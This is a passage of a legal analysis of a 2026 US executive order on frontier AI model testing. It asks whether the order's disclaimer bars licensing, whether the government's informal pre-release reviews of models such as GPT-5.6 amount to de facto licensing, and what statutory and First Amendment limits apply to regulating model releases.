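Critics on the right and left have read section 3(c) as a prohibition. The free-market R Street Institute states in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order "explicitly bars" mandatory licensing and preclearance. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order.

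The best evidence for this reading is the clause's breadth. The testing framework applies only to covered frontier models, but section 3(c) mentions all new AI models and covers everything from development to distribution. The president would not have needed such broad language just to clarify how the framework works.

But the verb does not fit a ban. Elsewhere in the order, the president gives named officials direct commands. For example, the attorney general "shall prioritize" certain prosecutions. Section 3(c) contains no command and only specifies how to interpret section 3. Similarly, if a lease provides that nothing in it authorizes the tenant to use the garage, the tenant can't claim the garage under the lease but can still rent it under a separate contract.

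The words "in this section" narrow the clause further, to one section of the order, but some accounts omit them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) applies the disclaimer to the whole order, as does *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, quotes the clause correctly. The error makes little practical difference, because the order's other sections mostly concern government cybersecurity and criminal prosecution, which are unlikely sources of a licensing power. It is a more serious mistake to infer from "this order does not authorize licensing" that "no agency may require a license". *License to Model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, avoids that mistake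 by reporting only that the order does not create licensing requirements.

### A rule for interpreting section 3

Read literally, section 3(c) bars officials only from treating section 3 as a source of power to license models. The words "in this section", "construed" and "authorize" support this reading.

One objection is that this reading would leave the clause with no effect, a result courts usually avoid. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system in this order anyway, because that would take a statute and the order invokes none.

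The clause still has some legal effect. A president can use an executive order to delegate powers that Congress gave the president, or to direct agencies to use their own. Without section 3(c), an official might argue that Trump, by asking agencies to identify covered models and help choose trusted partners, had directed them to use all their powers to make developers wait. If the Treasury Department, one of the agencies in charge of the framework, ordered a developer to hold back a model and cited only section 3(b), the developer could cite section 3(c) in response.

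The clause does not restrict how officials use the test results. An export-control letter based on a test result would get its legal authority from the export statute, so section 3(c) would not apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observes that section 3 rejects the idea of an "FDA for AI" but also creates a government benchmark for dangerous capability, which a mandatory system would need. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the order a mistake that was preparing the way for licensing.

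### A political assurance

On a third reading, section 3(c) is mainly a message to the industry. In section 1, the president refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and makes it national policy to work with private companies. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) says the order declared that the government would not force compliance on Silicon Valley, and describes the June controls as a reversal. Just Security's argument also supports this reading. If the order could not have created a licensing system, the president had little legal reason to disclaim one, but reassuring companies that feared licensing was a good political reason to do so.

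The second and third readings are compatible, since the second describes the clause's legal effect best and the third explains why its language is so broad. Lutnick therefore did not violate section 3(c), but companies had reason to feel misled if they had read the clause as a promise about how the administration would treat new models.

### Why export control survived

Section 5(a)(i) strengthens the legal conclusion. It preserves the kind of authority that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the secretary of commerce, so even a reader who finds section 3(c) ambiguous has a reason to interpret it narrowly.

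The order also gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role in section 3. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises this as a criticism, because Lutnick acted before the order's testing process could have begun. The same fact would help the government in court, because Lutnick was not using section 3, so a rule about how to interpret that section did not limit him.

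Section 5(a)(i) only preserves existing powers, so it provides no authority over a foreigner's remote use of a model if the 2018 Act does not cover that use. It is also narrower than some earlier versions. An older order on export enforcement, which GovInfo reproduces, preserved authority granted by "law, regulation, Executive Order, or Presidential Directive", while the 2026 clause mentions only law. The word "law" probably covers both of Lutnick's grounds, since one was a statute and the other a regulation issued under it.

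### Why a developer has nothing to sue on

Anthropic could not have sued Lutnick for violating section 3(c), because section 5(c) rules out enforceable rights. Deleting section 5(c) would not have helped much, since section 3(c) contains no instruction that officials could disobey. The claims MLex reported from Legion's lawsuit were therefore about the limits of statutes.

A clause like section 5(c) does not always keep an agency out of court. In April 2025, construction unions sued the Defense Department and the General Services Administration for allegedly refusing to follow a 2022 executive order that required labor agreements on large construction projects (Bloomberg Government, *Administration Ignoring Biden-Era Labor Order, Unions Say*, 2025). In May, in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Department of Defense*, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the agencies'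 policies.

The unions had two advantages that an AI developer would lack. The 2022 order rested on a procurement statute, and it gave the agencies a command, so a judge could compare their actions with the president's instructions. A developer challenging an export-control letter would also face the 2018 Act's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

### The clauses in other AI orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ended with essentially the same general provisions as Trump's order, preserving agencies' legal authority and creating no enforceable rights. Yet its section 4.2 imposed reporting duties under the Defense Production Act. Biden's order had no counterpart to section 3(c) of Trump's, although it didn't create a licensing system either.

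Trump's January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025) also preserved agencies' authority, while directing them to suspend, revise or rescind earlier actions. These standard provisions are therefore little help in judging whether an order is coercive. That depends on whether the order contains a command and whether a statute authorizes that command.

The December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains a different kind of limit. Section 8 directs two White House advisers to draft legislation overriding conflicting state laws, but they may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

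These carve-outs limit only what the advisers propose to Congress. They don't stop the litigation task force that the same order created from challenging a state's child-safety law. People have overread them too. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats them as the only areas in which states may pass stricter laws, but a president cannot grant or withdraw a state's power to legislate. Still, unlike section 3(c), the carve-outs are commands, because they forbid named officials to do something.

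### How courts treat savings clauses

The case most favorable to savings clauses is *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in July 2002. President George W. Bush had ordered agencies, "to the extent permitted by law", not to require or forbid labor agreements covering all contractors on a federally funded project. Maryland planned to require such an agreement for its share of a new bridge near Washington, and the Federal Highway Administration rejected the plan because of Bush's order. Unions sued, and a district judge blocked the order.

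The appeals court reversed, holding that a president may direct how subordinates use their legal powers and that the savings clause required them to follow the law wherever it conflicted with the president's policy. An agency might still apply the order unlawfully, but that possibility did not justify blocking the whole order, and anyone harmed could challenge the particular decision. The unions asked the Supreme Court for review. The Justice Department opposed the request in its filing in *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

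The court also distinguished President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills, which the Supreme Court had struck down. Truman's order took effect by itself. The court observed that if Truman had merely told the secretary of commerce to secure steel as far as the law allowed, the case would have been a "rather mundane" dispute about the secretary's statutory powers.

In *City & County of San Francisco v. Donald Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a savings clause did not make an executive order lawful. Trump had signed the order five days after taking office in 2017. It directed officials to make "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. San Francisco depended on federal money for about $1.2 billion of its $9.6 billion annual budget. The administration argued that the savings clause, "consistent with law,"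 confined the order to three grant programs that already had such a condition.

The court disagreed because Trump had clearly commanded officials to withhold nearly all grants without authority from Congress, and a general savings clause could not override specific language. The majority reasoned that judicial review would be meaningless if "consistent with law" were enough to make any order lawful. They distinguished *Allbaugh* because Trump's order "unambiguously commands action". They also gave no weight to a memo in which the attorney general had interpreted the order narrowly after a judge blocked it. Judge Fernandez dissented, finding the lawsuit premature and the district court's reading of the order unfair.

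The two decisions can be reconciled. A savings clause can settle what an ambiguous order means or limit how officials apply it, but it can't cancel a clear command. Under *Allbaugh*, a developer probably could not get Executive Order 14409 struck down just because officials might later turn the voluntary framework into licensing. The developer would have to wait for a specific decision to challenge. The Ninth Circuit's approach would then help the developer, because if the framework plainly required developers to wait for approval, officials could not defend it just by pointing to section 3(c).

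The Ninth Circuit also relied on the principle that specific language prevails over general language, which is the best legal argument for the ban reading. Section 3(c) is specific to AI models, while section 5(a)(i) appears in almost every order. But courts need this principle only when two provisions conflict, and a clause that declines to authorize licensing does not conflict with one that preserves powers from other sources. Public statements would not change this. The court considered what Trump and his officials had said about the 2017 order, but held that such statements could not alter an order's plain meaning.

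### Drafting a clause that would bind agencies

To turn section 3(c) into a ban, a president would have to change most of its working parts:

| Present wording or gap | Effect | Binding replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing in this section" | Concerns one possible source of power | "No agency, under any authority" |
| "construed to authorize" | Guides interpretation | "shall require" |
| No mention of exports or remote access | Invites a dispute over whether an export license restricts release | Name export licenses, is-informed letters and remote access |
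| Section 5(a)(i) preserves agencies' authority | Gives officials a reason to read the ban narrowly | "Notwithstanding section 5(a)(i)" |

The core of the new clause could read: "Notwithstanding section 5(a)(i), no agency shall, under any authority, require a license or other approval before a person develops, releases, exports or provides remote access to an AI model." A second sentence would state that the ban covers requirements imposed by letter.

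That version of the clause is probably too strict, since it would stop the Commerce Department from blocking the sale of a model's weights to a hostile army. A sensible president would add an exception, perhaps for cases where the president personally finds a serious threat and publishes the finding within a week. The clause would also have to yield where a statute requires a license. The Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier decision saying that a president may not ignore a statutory mandate "simply because of policy objections". The clause could therefore control officials only where Congress has left them a choice.

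Within those limits it would bind Lutnick, because under *Allbaugh* officials must carry out the president's lawful directions. But the president would be the main enforcer. A developer could not sue under the order if section 5(c) remained. Even without section 5(c), the president could not repeal the 2018 Act's limits on judicial review. If the president agreed with the secretary's letter, nobody inside the executive branch would stop the letter. In 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed the Justice Department's view that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it.

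A later president could revoke the ban as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Any regulations that agencies had adopted under the ban might survive for a while, which is why Trump also told agencies to revisit what they had done under Biden's order.

A statute would last longer because a president cannot repeal it alone. Repeal takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Unlike the president, Congress could also amend the 2018 Act and give developers a right to challenge a forbidden license requirement in court.

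## Whether a voluntary scheme can amount to licensing

An executive order that disclaims licensing doesn't settle whether developers need permission in practice. Critics as far apart as the progressive Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute think they now do, and call the result de facto licensing. These critics do not claim that any published rule makes developers wait. Their argument concerns how officials and companies behave:

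1. The government has shown that it can stop a release.
2. Developers expect to pay a high price if they refuse an official request.
3. Developers therefore wait for officials to agree before they release a model.
4. If firms have to wait for official agreement, the practice works as a license, whatever anyone calls it.

The argument that a voluntary scheme can amount to licensing depends most on whether developers actually wait to release their models. A developer that lets officials test its model but releases it on its own schedule is only taking part in voluntary testing. Critics with different politics rely mostly on the same two episodes, both from the summer of 2026, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

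### The power to stop a release

The first episode is the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official's account that the administration first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Commerce Department then sent its export-control letter. Transformer infers that officials wanted to block the models for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching them off. That is a guess about motives, but the sequence of events supports the simpler point that a compulsory order followed a request the company had declined.

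The legal basis for that order was doubtful, but no court ruled on it in the 18 days before the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement. A company deciding whether to defy officials has to consider the weeks before a court rules as well as its chances on appeal. The government can therefore stop a release in practice even if it might eventually lose in court.

### The price of refusing

The evidence that companies fear the government is mostly secondhand, because they seldom admit it in public. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, says that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to major laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells". These remarks date from late June, when Fable 5 was still offline,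 and companies may have become less wary since.

Londoño (2026) goes further in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, arguing that companies that do not submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The June episode does not quite show this, because Anthropic had let officials test its models before the launch. By the administration's account, the company got into trouble for refusing to pause or fix a model. Other developers could conclude that refusing a direct request is dangerous and that taking part in the tests offers little protection.

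Besides export controls, the government can use its contracts to put pressure on developers that sell to it. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been fighting since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

### GPT-5.6: thirteen days of waiting

In the second episode, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted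 to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ:

- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Taken alone, that would be notification.
- A WIRED article, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, reports executives' explanation that the company sends the government a list and gets feedback. That could be consultation.
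- Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, which would be preclearance.

The government's index of withheld records favors the last account, because the first message clearing partners for early access is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. But Lutnick also allowed approved organizations to use Mythos 5 on June 26, so the message may have concerned that model instead.

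CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on July 7, in a story dated July 8, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The public launch followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview. A White House official disputed the account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

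OpenAI clearly waited. In a social media post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and was holding back at the government's request. It is less clear what would have happened if officials had not answered. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless the additional tests raised concerns. That sounds more like a review, in which release goes ahead unless someone objects, than a license. But OpenAI had no published deadline after which it could safely treat silence as consent.

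### Releases since August

Both episodes came before the administration finished its voluntary framework, so the releases since then are a better test of whether waiting has become normal. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Models at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

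The review does not seem to have held Astra back. OpenAI gave the model first to a limited group of organizations and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had slowed the release earlier, but it did so to add its own safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the launch in terms of the company's safeguards and does not mention the government's review. The release therefore shows that OpenAI treats federal review as routine, but not that it needed the government's approval.

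Anthropic's releases are similarly ambiguous. On September 1 it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to some American organizations, tbreak reported. According to FedScoop, an Anthropic executive said the company had "worked very closely with the White House" to roll out its models as quickly as possible. The statement implies the White House could affect the timing, though officials might have been helping as well as giving permission. The limit on Mythos 5.1 proves little about the White House's role, because Anthropic had already chosen to restrict an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April, as The Information noted.

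Less is known about the rest of the fall. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders usually learn of a review only if a company mentions it. There is therefore good evidence that the developer of GPT-5.6 waited for official agreement, but not that developers have generally done so since August.

### Four objections

Executive Order 14409 does not punish a developer for declining a review, and critics have not produced a document that does. But a penalty under another law can have the same effect if companies expect officials to use it. Lutnick explicitly tied such a penalty to Anthropic's commitments in a June 30 letter, which withdrew the license requirement but reserved the right to restore it if the company broke them. No comparable letter to another developer is public, so other companies have to guess what would happen if they refused a review.

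One objection is that Anthropic was an exceptional case. It had a long-running quarrel with the administration, which Transformer acknowledges makes the motive for the shutdown hard to judge. The GPT-5.6 case partly answers this objection, because officials restricted that model without any known quarrel with OpenAI. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber", which describes a policy toward a class of models. However, Anthropic remains the only developer known to have received an order, since OpenAI received a request.

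**Developers have other reasons to cooperate.** Testing helps them find flaws, and the main laboratories had agreed to it before the export-control letter. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also accepted federal review under the new order by June 5, a week before the letter. Companies also want government-related business. AWS began offering Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on its release day in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for government and regulated customers (AWS, 2026).

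These reasons explain the testing well, but not why OpenAI let officials vet its customers. According to Axios, the company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. It also publicly opposed making this the "long-term default". In any case, mixed motives do not refute the argument, which depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Many drivers would learn to drive safely without a licensing law, but the law still applies to them.

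The administration insists that participation is voluntary. That assurance has some value, because a company later punished for launching without approval could cite it in response. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as continuing self-regulation, which is also consistent with the official position. But the statement about GPT-5.6 is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for approval. The official who made it also cited the June 2 order as barring mandatory licensing, less than four weeks after the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to get a license. If a leading developer declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences, that would be much better evidence that the scheme is voluntary than any White House statement.

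The United States has made arrangements that resemble licensing for some AI models, but the record does not show that it licenses AI models in general. For two weeks, the government ran something close to preclearance for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's arrangement since June 30 resembles a license more closely because its conditions continue after release. Neither arrangement covers the open models that the framework reportedly excludes.

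### When a request becomes a threat

Courts have long recognized that officials can coerce people without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that could not ban a book or punish anyone. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it recommended obscenity prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer usually visited afterward to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies.

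The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors could ignore. The Court disagreed, noting that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It held the practice unconstitutional because the commission suppressed publications without the safeguards of a court process. The justices did not rule out genuine consultation, in which officials help a business comply with a valid law. By the same reasoning, CAISI can tell a developer about a flaw without coercing it.

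*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied this principle to a regulator's pressure on insurers. The association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing technical violations if the insurer stopped covering gun groups. A unanimous Supreme Court held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. An official violates the amendment if a reasonable person would understand her to be threatening government action to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording, tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

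An AI developer would have to prove a threat of this kind, show that the threat caused its loss, and show that officials were aiming at protected speech. OpenAI would have a mixed case on the threat:

| Factor | Evidence for a threat to OpenAI | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording and tone** | Lutnick reportedly wanted approval from all relevant agencies | The White House offices made a request |
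| **Regulatory power** | Lutnick had just used export controls against a competitor | The two offices that made the request do not issue export licenses |
| **How the company took it** | OpenAI accepted limits that it publicly opposed | Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its situation voluntary |
| **Mention of consequences** | Anthropic's shutdown was an obvious warning | No public account describes an explicit threat |

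The weak legal position of the White House offices would not by itself defeat the claim, because Rhode Island's commission had no power to punish anyone either. Even if a court treated a model's answers as speech, OpenAI would have to prove that officials wanted to suppress that speech, which would be much harder. The commission objected to what books contained, and Vullo allegedly objected to gun advocacy, while officials restricted GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability. A developer would have a better case if an official delayed its model until the developer changed how the model answered questions about the president.

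Customers would also have to establish standing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users lacked standing to challenge federal pressure on platforms because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgment, were likely to cause them future harm. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would similarly have to show that OpenAI would have released it without the government's request.

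Even a plaintiff with good evidence might not recover damages. In 2025 the appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable. A developer could instead ask a judge to order officials to stop, but it would have to sue the same officials whose goodwill it wanted for its next release. The doctrine therefore protects AI companies much better against political demands about content than against security requests, even if those requests delay releases as effectively as a license would.

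### What a formal license would add

Londoño, who had welcomed the order's voluntary approach in June, was calling the process "a licensing system in disguise" by mid-July and arguing that it was worse than a formal one. Londoño also opposes an "FDA for AI", but points out that such a system would at least have to make decisions on technical grounds, explain them and allow appeals. The practice around GPT-5.6 lacked most of this:

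| | Typical formal license | GPT-5.6 in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | A statute or published rule | None published |
| **Deadline** | Congress can set one | None published; the wait lasted 13 days |
| **Reasons** | The agency explains a refusal | Unnamed sources cited security concerns |
| **Record** | An application, evidence and a decision | Meetings, customer lists and private feedback |
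| **Appeal** | Usually to a court | No formal decision to challenge |

A public standard would help a developer design its safeguards before spending money on a launch. A record would make favoritism easier to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and secretly exclude the other.

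Formality also matters for safety. If criminals had used GPT-5.6 for a major attack in July, OpenAI could have pointed to CAISI's tests, while the White House could have replied that it never approved the release. A signed decision would name the official responsible and record the evidence the official had. Under the informal practice, the public cannot tell whether officials let a model through too easily.

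But calling something a license does not guarantee these protections. Even ordinary export licenses are subject to little judicial review, so an AI licensing law would have to provide explicitly for an appeal.

### The case for informality

Informal oversight is fast. Officials and OpenAI went from a limited preview to a public launch in 13 days, while the FCC took 18 months to revoke China Telecom's authorizations after security agencies recommended it. Informal oversight is also flexible, because officials could limit access to about 20 companies at first, ask for more tests and then widen access without amending a regulation. When a new model has an ability that no rule covers, informal oversight may be the only way to respond before the model is in general use.

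In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, defended informal testing. It cited a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that laboratories give models with materially new capabilities to CAISI a few weeks before release, so that the government could respond through existing channels. This would need no new law. The institute warned that any formal choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. This is a serious objection to licensing, but a later administration can also inherit informal practices, which have fewer legal limits.

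An informal process also works best for companies that can send experts to Washington and call the commerce secretary. A new developer may not know whom to ask. Even the companies with the best access want clearer rules. Axios reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to codify a review process. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, told Politico that the industry wanted to avoid "a one-off license process" for each release. Large companies may expect formal rules to burden their smaller competitors more, but they also benefit from being able to plan a launch.

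Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the system was "almost vibes-based" and blamed the administration for failing to hire experts in advance. He also claimed there was an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but that was soon out of date. Fable 5 returned on July 1 and GPT-5.6 became public on July 9. The speed in July depended on a few officials giving one model their full attention, which they might not be able to do if five developers finished models in the same week.

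A formal process need not be slow. For the most capable AI models, Congress could copy the 30-day default for human drug trials and require officials to put any objection in writing. That would keep most of the speed of the GPT-5.6 review and give the developer a date on which it could release the model without waiting for a call from officials.

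## What the Constitution and statutes allow

Officials need no special power to ask a developer for a model or to offer the developer advice. A federal official needs a statute to make a developer report, delay a release or apply for permission, and that statute must respect the developer's constitutional rights.

### Why an executive order is not enough

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He cited the general powers of the presidency, not a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

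Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, whether the president may act depends on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

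A president who ordered every frontier developer to get a license would be in a somewhat stronger legal position than Truman was when he seized the steel mills, because Congress has not rejected the idea. But Congress has not authorized licensing either, and Truman's national defense argument failed even in wartime. A Just Security article predicts that courts would quickly block a permitting process with no arguable basis in statute. Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act also limits agencies' orders and sanctions to the authority Congress has delegated.

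States can license businesses without authorization from Congress, although Congress can override their laws. The constitutional rules on speech and due process also apply to states.

### Old statutes and new subjects

A president who wanted to require licenses without a new law would need authority from an existing statute. That is difficult under the major questions doctrine, by which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before they read a statute as giving the executive branch power over a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it shift the country's electricity supply from coal toward gas, wind and solar power.

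Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a system of approval for AI models. Although they support restricting dangerous models, they find no agency with a general power to do so. They also examine the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to impose reporting duties. The Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of others and stop people from hoarding scarce materials. These powers help the government obtain supplies, whereas a licensing system would keep a product off the market. Model weights are also not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. The Act might therefore support notification, but it is a poor basis for preclearance or licensing.

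The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) looks more promising. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, the Act allows the president to regulate or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

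Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Quoting Jackson's opinion in the steel case, he warned that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only two other justices joined that part. Three more thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to decide the case, and the dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. A challenger to an emergency order on AI therefore cannot count on a majority to apply the doctrine, although six justices refused to find a vast power in the general word "regulate".

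The decision that stopped the tariffs would do less to stop an AI export order, because IEEPA mentions licenses and lets the president prohibit exports but does not mention tariffs. Requiring a license to send model weights abroad would be close to that text, but requiring one to release a model to Americans would not, because a sale by an American company to an American customer may involve no foreign interest. IEEPA also protects informational materials, a limit that the Harvard Law Review essay connects with First Amendment values.

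Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic cited the 2018 export-control law instead of IEEPA, but a challenger could still use some of Roberts's reasoning. He counted the lack of precedent and the breadth of the claimed power against the tariffs, and critics made both complaints about the letter. The comparison is limited, however, because tariffs are taxes, which only Congress can impose in peacetime, and because Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs.

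Congress could remove these doubts by passing a licensing law, since its power over interstate commerce easily covers a model sold nationwide. The law would have to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which statutes rarely fail to do. The slow pace of rulemaking is a bigger obstacle. A major rule normally spends up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and then up to 90 more days in final review. Getting approval for the forms an agency uses to collect information can take over 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from these steps. That would help an agency keep up with new models, but it would also remove outsiders' main chance to point out that a proposed test doesn't measure what the agency thinks it does.

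### Are weights, code and answers speech?

A clear statute can still violate the First Amendment if it restricts speech. Courts first faced a version of this issue over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version of a program that people can read. The government told him he needed an export license.

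In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work, so the export rules made scientists get permission to publish. It also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse and lacked safeguards such as judicial review.

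The panel's ruling for Bernstein is not binding precedent, though lawyers can still cite its reasoning. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before any rehearing took place.

Two other appeals courts soon ruled on whether the First Amendment protects code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that it protects source code in general, much as it protects a musical score that few people can read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through code, but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did.

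In February 2026 the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) took a narrower view. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people without a manufacturer's license. The court held that the First Amendment covers a use of code only if that use expresses ideas. Judges must consider who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The court gave the example of kicking someone in the shins, which communicates the idea of kicking but is not protected speech. Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files expressed. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement among the appeals courts.

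No Supreme Court decision settles how these cases apply to AI, and the answer probably differs for each part of a model:

- **Weights** have the weakest claim. Mark and Scher compare them to object code, because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one.
- **Training code** has a stronger claim. Engineers write it in readable languages and exchange ideas through it, although a court might give a company's private code less protection than an academic's.
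- **Outputs** probably receive protection as the speech of the person using the model, or because readers have a right to receive them. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees and argues that AI outputs are not protected speech.
- **Research papers** are plainly speech.

The argument about weights is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the Third Circuit points out that the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on it. The Second Circuit assumed that object code can be speech between programmers. Mark and Scher are still probably right about the ordinary case, in which a company loads weights onto its servers to run a commercial service. But a researcher who publishes a small model's weights so that colleagues can check a paper's claims is doing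 something much closer to what Bernstein did.

A model's outputs create the greatest difficulty for a licensing law. Models mostly produce text, so a rule against releasing one also prevents every answer it would have given. A developer would argue that the government cannot regulate the model without regulating speech. The government would reply that it is regulating the ability to break into a network, as New Jersey regulates the ability to print a gun.

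### When a license becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, either through an order not to publish or a rule requiring the speaker to get permission first. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. But not every license that affects a speaker is a prior restraint. For example, a permit to build a newspaper's new office isn't one, because it has no close connection with what the paper prints.

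Laws that kept AI research secret would face the greatest legal difficulty. In 1971 the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another paper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher acknowledge that a speculative danger from an AI paper would probably not meet Stewart's standard.

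The legal limits on government review of a model's release depend largely on what officials examine. They would be judging what a model does if they measured whether it can break into networks, but what it says if they asked whether its answers about vaccines were acceptable. Instructions for making a pathogen are harder to classify, because they are text but the danger comes from someone carrying them out.

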